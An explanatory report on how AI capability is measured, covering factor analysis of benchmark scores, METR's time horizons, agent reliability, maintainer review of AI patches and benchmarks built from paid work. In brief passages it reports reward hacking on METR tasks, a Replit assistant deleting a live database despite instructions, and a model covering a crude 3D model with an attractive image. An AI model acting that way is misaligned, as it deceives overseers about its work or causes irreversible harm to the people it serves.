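Narrow coverage would matter less if ability were general, so that models good at science questions were also good at professional tasks. Benchmark makers often provide little evidence of what their tests measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites Bean and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity and only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

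Zhu examined whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with tools, measure something that other benchmarks don't. Zhu used data from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of July 6, 2026. The data cover 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic: GDPval, τ²-bench, a banking test and a test of work at a computer's command line. The other eight cover areas such as scientific knowledge, coding and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results are based on those.

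The study uses factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human test results. Imagine a table of school marks. If pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them, a single hidden quantity, such as general ability, could explain most of the pattern. If marks in French and German also rise and fall together in a way that general ability doesn't explain, there may be a second quantity, such as a talent for languages. These hidden quantities are called factors. In Zhu's study, the models take the place of the pupils and the benchmarks take the place of the subjects. For each benchmark,

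score = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *e*.

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the model's levels on the factors, the loadings *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how strongly this benchmark depends on each factor, and *e* is the part of the score specific to the benchmark.

With enough factors, this formula can fit almost any table, so a researcher needs a rule for when to stop. Zhu compares the real table with same-sized tables of random numbers, and counts a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor does in nearly all the random tables. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes one unit of variation, for a total of 12. The first factor accounted for 9.53 units, far above its threshold of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor counts under this rule, so the economic benchmarks do not form a second.

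Part of this agreement could come from the passage of time. Children's height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, and newer models likewise tend to be better at everything. Zhu therefore subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date predicts and repeated the analysis. One factor still remained. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first one's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty around that fall is large enough to include no change.

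The three-factor version put the four economic benchmarks on one factor. But a test of hard coding tasks and a test of broad knowledge also had high loadings on that factor, so it isn't clearly a factor for economic work.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven, using either the average of those eleven scores or three factors estimated from them. Zhu fitted each prediction on four fifths of the models and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every model had been in the test group. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement is small, but its uncertainty interval excludes zero.

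This improvement appeared with two prediction methods that add up weighted scores. With two others, which sort models into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits, the three factors did worse than the average. Those methods were also less accurate overall. Under the main method, the three factors improved predictions slightly more, on average, for the eight other benchmarks than for the economic ones. A single index seems to miss some information, but that information isn't specific to economic tasks.

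The 77% gives some support to forecasters who rely on a single index, since a model's average on other tests predicts much of its standing on tests that imitate professional work. However, the eleven benchmarks used for each prediction included the other three economic ones. Zhu did not hide all four at once to test how well academic scores alone predict them.

Critics can point out that predicting how models rank is different from knowing what they can do. Every model could fail at a kind of work that all twelve benchmarks leave out, and the correlations would look the same. An index that tracks release date closely can also be good at telling old models from new ones but much less helpful to a firm choosing between two models released in the same month. Zhu compared benchmark scores only with other benchmark scores, not with accepted repairs, hours saved or money earned.

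## Measuring AI by task length and reliability

An 80% score on SWE-bench means little to someone who doesn't know the test. METR's time horizon restates test results in hours of human work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople widely share the chart of these horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports that depends on whose hours METR counted, which tasks it chose and how often a model has to succeed.

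### From success rates to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 automatically graded tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as recognizing which of four files is a script, take seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

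Professionals with about five years of experience on average then attempted most of the tasks. The human time for a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts distort less. For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had to rely on researchers' estimates. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the logarithm of the human time:

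*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 5 to 10 hours.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats the clear trend as a sign that the horizon measures something real. Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

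A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is also assumed to be new to the project, as a freelancer would be. In a small test on repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and that the agents' success was in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a maintainer would need only 7 to 24 minutes for a contractor's two-hour task. The payroll firm's senior developer, who knows the code, should therefore expect a two-hour horizon to cover much less than two hours of their own work.

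The choice of people whose times are used to measure task length can also affect the trend. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The SWE-bench Verified times were estimates of how long engineers with a few hours' familiarity with the code would take. Those estimates fell especially far below contractors' times on the easiest repairs, which made early models look weaker and growth look faster.

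### Messy tasks and real work

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task was novel or involved limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar pace on both messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

That is consistent with Jurkovic's estimate that performance on messy tasks lagged performance on tidy ones by 7 to 15 months. If the lag stays constant, a forecast based on tidy tasks will be about a year early but right about where progress is heading. The evidence covers a limited range of messiness, though, because even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out much slower progress on the full range of tasks that automating a software engineer's job would require.

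METR later found similar exponential growth in other domains, but with different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a horizon of several hours on software tasks but a few minutes on tasks in another occupation.

Even within AI research, horizons on real work can be much shorter than the chart suggests. Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

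The contractors' unfamiliarity with the code could explain much of this difference. If the companies' estimates of human time assume someone who knows the project, unfamiliarity alone would account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for messiness, errors in the extrapolation and everything else. This calculation is rough because the 5 to 18 comes from a few repairs at METR. Despite the short horizons, agents appear to be improving at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

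### Why the required success rate matters

Few employers would accept an assistant who fails half the time, unless checking the work is quick and a failure does no harm. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

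These two points determine the whole fitted curve. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/β).

With *h* at 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, β is about 0.58. The formula then gives a 95% horizon of about 2 minutes.

This number comes from extrapolating the curve, and nobody has measured it. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at such high success rates. The result is very sensitive to the curve's slope. Across the models in their paper, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, while for Opus 4.5 it was almost 11 times shorter. If it had been 5 times shorter for Opus 4.5, the same calculation would give 9 to 10 minutes.

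The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time may also fail in the range that matters most here. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming it was linear. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, although it rises almost steadily elsewhere. Within that range, human time therefore tells us little about where a model's success rate reaches 95%. The result also means that extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

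Requiring higher reliability may only delay when AI becomes useful for a task. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon, which doubled every 207. At that pace, a fivefold gap takes about 16 months to close. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it has not measured them. If the 2-minute figure for Opus 4.5 were right, the delay for a task that needs 95% reliability could be several years.

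### How errors add up, and when retrying helps

Agents may fail more often on longer tasks because they have more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described agents as having more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

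The chance of success is higher if the agent can notice and undo its mistakes. If it catches every error and retries the step once, the chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 99%. If it catches only nine errors in ten, the chance is still about 90%.

Some evidence suggests that models have become better at this. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, and its failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

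Retrying a whole task helps less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed third benefits from more attempts. If each attempt at those tasks has a 50% chance of success, three attempts raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 63%. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, three attempts would raise it to 88%. Retrying also requires someone to recognize which attempt succeeded.

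This variation between tasks helps explain the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is larger, so some tasks must be hard for models for reasons other than their length.

Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The payroll firm can retry a repair after a failed test, but it can't easily take back wages it has already paid.

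### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues argue that a success rate leaves out much of what makes an agent dependable. They divide reliability into four parts and define twelve measures of it, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous.

| Part | What it covers | An example of how they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts turn out alike | Run the same task several times |
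| Robustness | Whether small changes or faults lower success | Reword the request, or make a tool fail |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Compare stated confidence with success |
| Safety | Whether the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this does | Have a language model look for violations |

Their overall score averages the first three parts. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

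Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks showed that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, despite gains in capability. Models from different companies had similar results.

Part of that finding may come from the definitions. If an agent succeeds at a task a share *p* of the time, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds nine times in ten gets 0.64. A model that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore falls from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, since they want to measure reliability independently of ability. But their result doesn't show that better models fail as often as their predecessors.

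Being able to predict an agent's failures has practical value. At the payroll firm, checking the 60 attempts that produced no accepted repair took 30 hours. If the agent could recognize those bugs in advance and leave them to people, the firm would save 80 hours instead of 50, with the same number of accepted repairs.

### At the limit of the measure

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

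A January update by METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still small. Human times are uncertain too. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the updated set has 162 tasks, excluding the very short ones, and only 96 of them have measured human times.

Time horizons are also uncertain because a model may pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious attempts, and human reviewers decide whether to change their scores. These decisions can change the horizon a lot because the fitted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On Opus 4.5's curve, if rescoring lowered the success rate at the old horizon from 50% to 40% without changing the slope, the horizon would fall by about half.

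METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, while people are better value on larger ones. In a first test, which involved making a small language model train faster, six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The test gives credit for partial progress, unlike the all-or-nothing scoring of the time horizon. But METR considers its estimate of the human cost, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, very uncertain.

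The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues measured task length again with a new set of tasks. The set includes much longer tasks than before, but the times people would take to complete them are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

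The update also included work that requires judgment, where models did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models fell short of people when scoring philosophical arguments. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

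## Work that passes the test but not professional review

An automatic grader checks only what its tests cover. The person who has to use the work also cares whether it is easy to maintain, follows the organization's rules and leaves everything else working. In open-source software, this person is a maintainer. Outsiders can propose a change to the public code by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer either merges into the project or sends back for revisions. Researchers can therefore compare maintainers' decisions with a grader's.

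METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average, and the agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four attempts passed all the tests, but none was fit to merge as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had an error in its main function. In one case the agent's code did exactly what the human version did, but it was longer and didn't use a function the project already had. Both projects have unusually high standards, so the same work might have passed review elsewhere.

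### Maintainers compared with the grader

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The code came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, or sets of changes, for these problems that the projects had already merged.

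METR hid each patch's author from the maintainers, though they may have recognized some of the human patches or guessed from the style. It asked them to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, an exception that favored the AI. They also had to work without the projects' usual automatic checks.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had once merged every one of them. Reviewers differ, and some of their objections are matters of taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

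normalized acceptance = AI acceptance rate / human acceptance rate.

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches and 68% of the human patches, the model's normalized score is 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores don't need this adjustment, because all the human patches pass its tests.

On average, normalized acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's score (standard error 2.7). Without normalization, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the grader and that the maintainers would accept about 23%, or 33% after normalization. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after normalization.

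METR treats the 68% as exact in its error estimates, but it comes from only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end, so it would remain either way. The maintainers of all three projects were stricter than the grader, by 18 points at scikit-learn, 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest.

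The study could still overstate the gap, because METR assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. It checked this assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and the maintainers found that the grader had wrongly failed a patch on only one problem. That sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests among the problems that models often fail.

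For each rejected patch, the maintainers chose one of three main reasons: the code was of poor quality (for instance, it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions), it broke something else in the project, or it failed to fix the problem despite passing the tests. Some patches were rejected for the last reason, so the gap isn't only about style.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained few additional acceptances, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas its predecessor's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

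### Whether the gap is growing

If maintainers' acceptance rises more slowly than benchmark scores, forecasts that extrapolate the scores will be increasingly wrong. METR found that acceptance rose more slowly by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. This gives a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with no difference in growth.

The estimate comes from only five models. When METR repeated the calculation with only the four that were state of the art when they came out, leaving out GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The results also varied by project. According to METR, acceptance grew 21 points a year more slowly than the grader's score at Sphinx and 24 points more slowly at pytest, but 12 points faster at scikit-learn.

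The slower growth, if it is real, doesn't mean that reviewers are accepting a smaller share of the patches that pass. If they always accepted 58% of those patches, acceptance would rise by only 5.8 points for every 10-point rise in the grader's score. METR's raw and normalized trends together imply that the grader's score rose by about 28 points a year and normalized acceptance by about 18, compared with the roughly 16 points that a constant 58% share would have produced.

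Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better* reads the same acceptance rates more pessimistically. It predicts each model's acceptance rate from those of the other models, and finds that a constant rate predicts slightly better than a rising line (average squared error of 0.0100 versus 0.0129). It concludes that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year, but five data points are too few to support that conclusion. Acceptance rates can also stay flat while the work gets closer to acceptable, as happened when Claude Opus 4 moved from failing tests to failing on quality.

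METR also converted both scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the grader, and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. These figures are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes a reply from Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, that even two- to tenfold gaps close fast if AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take about 8 to 16 months. But this assumes that the horizon based on maintainers' judgments doubles as fast as other measures of capability, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether it does.

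### Feedback and newer models

METR thinks better prompts and set-ups could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that models are fundamentally unable to satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. OpenAI notes that the pull requests behind such benchmarks often resulted from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The study therefore compares AI's first drafts with human work that may have gone through several rounds of revision.

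The closest thing to a replication with 2026 models is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects, along with the conditions a patch must meet. A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero, while the score for other patches also depends on style and readability. Tests and language models check the patches against these conditions, so maintainers don't read each patch as they did for METR.

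Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the June 2026 launch, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% or more on the 50 easiest tasks, so whether AI's work is acceptable evidently depends heavily on the task. Lu and colleagues also wanted hard tasks and give no human baseline like METR's 68%, so their scores don't show what share of ordinary pull requests a maintainer would accept.

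One of their examples shows a flaw that a grader checking only behavior would miss. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but anyone who later changed where the function sends its warnings would have redirected only the first line of these.

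Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions*, tested whether agents follow projects' written rules. They turned the contributor guidelines of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified into 823 automatic checks, then ran four models in two set-ups. On average the models solved 82% of the problems in one set-up and 84% in the other, but they broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Rules differ between projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask forbids one. Even when told to look for the rules, agents did so in only 28.9% of runs. Giving them the rules in a single file raised compliance by about nine percentage points. But a broken rule doesn't always lead to rejection, and a busy maintainer might not notice that a message is a few characters too long.

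AI-written code also shows signs of improvement since METR's studies. Inadequate tests were among the most common faults in METR's 2025 comparison. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) sampled AI-written tests from one project and reports critical flaws in 10.3% of those by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, compared with 3.7% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and later models.

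Acceptance rates in everyday use look much higher than METR's. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of agents' pull requests for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), although many of these changes introduced new quality warnings. Both rates can be right, because in everyday use people choose which tasks to give an agent and can correct the result before anyone merges it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects merged most pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code, but nearly half of them only after human revision. It also cites a finding that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review, so a merge doesn't always mean a person judged the work acceptable.

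### When checking costs more than it saves

Imperfect work can still save time if it is quick to check and repair. Let *w* be the time a person needs to do the work without AI, *c* the time to describe the task and check the result, *q* the chance that the result is acceptable as delivered, and *r* the time to repair it if it isn't. Delegating saves time on average when

*c* + (1 − *q*) × *r* < *w*.

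If a failed attempt is useless, the person has to start again, so *r* equals *w* and the condition becomes *q* > *c*/*w*. For example, if checking takes a third as long as doing the work, a third of the results have to be acceptable for delegation to break even.

METR's 2025 comparison provides rough values for the formula. None of the 15 attempts was acceptable, so *q* was zero, and METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, compared with 78 minutes for the original work. Delegation would have saved time only if describing and checking the work took less than 36 minutes. For the four attempts that passed the tests, the estimated repair time was 26 minutes, which would leave up to 52 minutes for checking if they were tasks of average length. METR's researchers made these estimates without asking the projects' developers and call them very rough. According to METR, the gap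 between graders and maintainers also makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial with developers slightly less surprising.

The times in the next example are illustrative, and the two success rates come from METR's 2026 averages. The payroll firm's developer takes 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand, and 25 minutes to describe it to the agent and check the repair. A manager who relies on the benchmark expects 58% of repairs to be acceptable, but the developer accepts 33%. The table shows the average effect per bug.

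| Share of repairs acceptable | If a failed repair means starting again (60 minutes) | If a failed repair takes 30 minutes to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Saves 10 minutes | Saves 22 minutes |
| 33% | Loses 5 minutes | Saves 15 minutes |

If the developer has to start again after every failure, the manager's forecast is wrong even about whether the agent saves time, but if she can fix failures in half an hour, the agent is worth using at either success rate. A benchmark that records only passes and failures doesn't measure this repair time. Checking time also varies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) reports that complex changes take more effort to review, which may make developers less willing to merge them.

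AI could also do the checking, but it may miss many faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Wang, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches to review, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stricter tests showed that 55 of them were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model at any setting accepted fewer. Some acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 patches the problem description may not have required what the stricter tests checked.

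The formula assumes that checking finds every fault. When it doesn't, the calculation must also include the time lost to missed faults. Suppose an AI reviewer takes only two minutes of the developer's time, never rejects a good repair and misses 45% of the bad ones. If 58% of repairs are good and she starts again whenever the reviewer rejects one, she saves 44 minutes per bug before counting the missed faults. But about 19 in every 100 repairs contain an unnoticed fault. If these faults each take up more than about four hours of the firm's time on average, delegation loses time overall. A mistake that reaches thousands of payslips could easily take up more than that.

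## Benchmarks built from paid work

A software maintainer decides whether a patch is good enough to use. In most other work, a client or manager judges whether the result is good enough, usually in private. Three benchmarks try to reproduce that judgment with tasks taken from paid work or modeled on it. OpenAI built GDPval, the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit) and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, and Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, built APEX-Agents. In early 2026, the same OpenAI model looked fairly close to professional level on GDPval but almost useless on the Remote Labor Index.

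### Where the tasks come from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and industrial engineers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The occupations are well paid or employ many people, and their work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. The tasks each require a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and take a professional about seven hours on average. The main results cover 220 of the tasks, which OpenAI has made public.

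Most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are jobs that freelancers had already done. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe buying samples of past work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects' prices add up to $143,991. The average project took 28.9 hours, but half took 11.5 hours or less.

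The tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) come from staged projects. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days acting out each project, with one expert playing the customer. The 33 projects produced an average of 166 files each, including emails and spreadsheets. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that require an agent to find the right information in these files. Other experts tried a fifth of the tasks and took an average of 1.4 hours per task.

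Two of the benchmarks are harder because of how their makers selected or revised the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Vidgen and colleagues let their experts test tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then make them harder. Those three models all scored about 18% on the finished benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the experts had not tested against, scored 24% and 23%. The revisions may have put the first three at a disadvantage, although Grok 4 was not used in the testing either and scored only 15%.

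All three benchmarks leave out physical work and conversations with clients or colleagues. GDPval also omits tasks that depend on a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index omits work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as improving a website's position in search results.

### Who judges, and what counts as success

For GDPval, a professional from the same occupation compares the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. The professional can sometimes guess anyway, because models' work has recognizable patterns, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The most commonly quoted score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

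Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost. In about 29% of the ratings, they judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for example because it contained a dangerous error. In another 23%, they preferred GPT-5's work after all. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5's success rate was about 39%, so if these ratings are typical of its losses, only about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. A GDPval score can therefore be much lower than the share of work that an employer could use.

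The Remote Labor Index measures the automation rate, the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good as the paid professional's. Three trained evaluators compare the two, consider whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and decide by majority vote. Evaluations took 11 minutes on average, partly because evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

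These evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every deliverable fails. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, along with 50 random comparisons. They found no wrongly rejected work among the 50, but a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at launch.

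In APEX-Agents, an AI judge checks each answer against one to ten statements written by experts. An agent passes a task only if its answer satisfies all of them. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from one file and the earnings from another. The best agent at launch satisfied 39.5% of the statements on average but passed only 24.0% of the tasks. It passed 36.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts and 13.4% all eight times.

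The AI judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 such statements. An AI judge did much worse on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge that the organization had adjusted to match human decisions about earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked models in roughly the right order. Judging these projects requires opening files in professional software and inspecting them, which AI agents are bad at. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

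GDPval-AA is a separate version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), it uses only the public tasks and has Gemini 3 Pro choose between the work of two models. Artificial Analysis uses these choices to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The comparisons don't include human work, so a rating shows how a model compares with other models but not how close it is to a professional.

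### One model, three scores

The table shows how the best scores have changed. They are not three measurements of the same thing.

| Benchmark | Average human time | Typical output | Best score at launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 1–2 hours | Short written answers | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026) |
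| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | Designs, 3D models, video and audio | 2.5% (Manus, an agent product) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Even scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports that its APEX-Agents results differ from those on the public leaderboard, partly because the leaderboard lets models reason for as long as possible and uses a newer version of the simulated software.

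The same model can score very differently on these benchmarks. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting and passed 23% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Differences between the benchmarks' tasks help explain the gap.

In one GDPval task, the model takes the role of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a price quote. It is given the prices in a spreadsheet, has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers the quote in another spreadsheet.

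In one APEX-Agents task, the agent has to determine whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. It has to find the facts among files that also cover an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws.

One project in the Remote Labor Index is to redesign an apartment from a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The client wants three bathroom designs with realistic images and 3D models, six furniture layouts, and plans for the lighting, electrical equipment and floors. The professional took 22 hours to produce these items, about two dozen in all.

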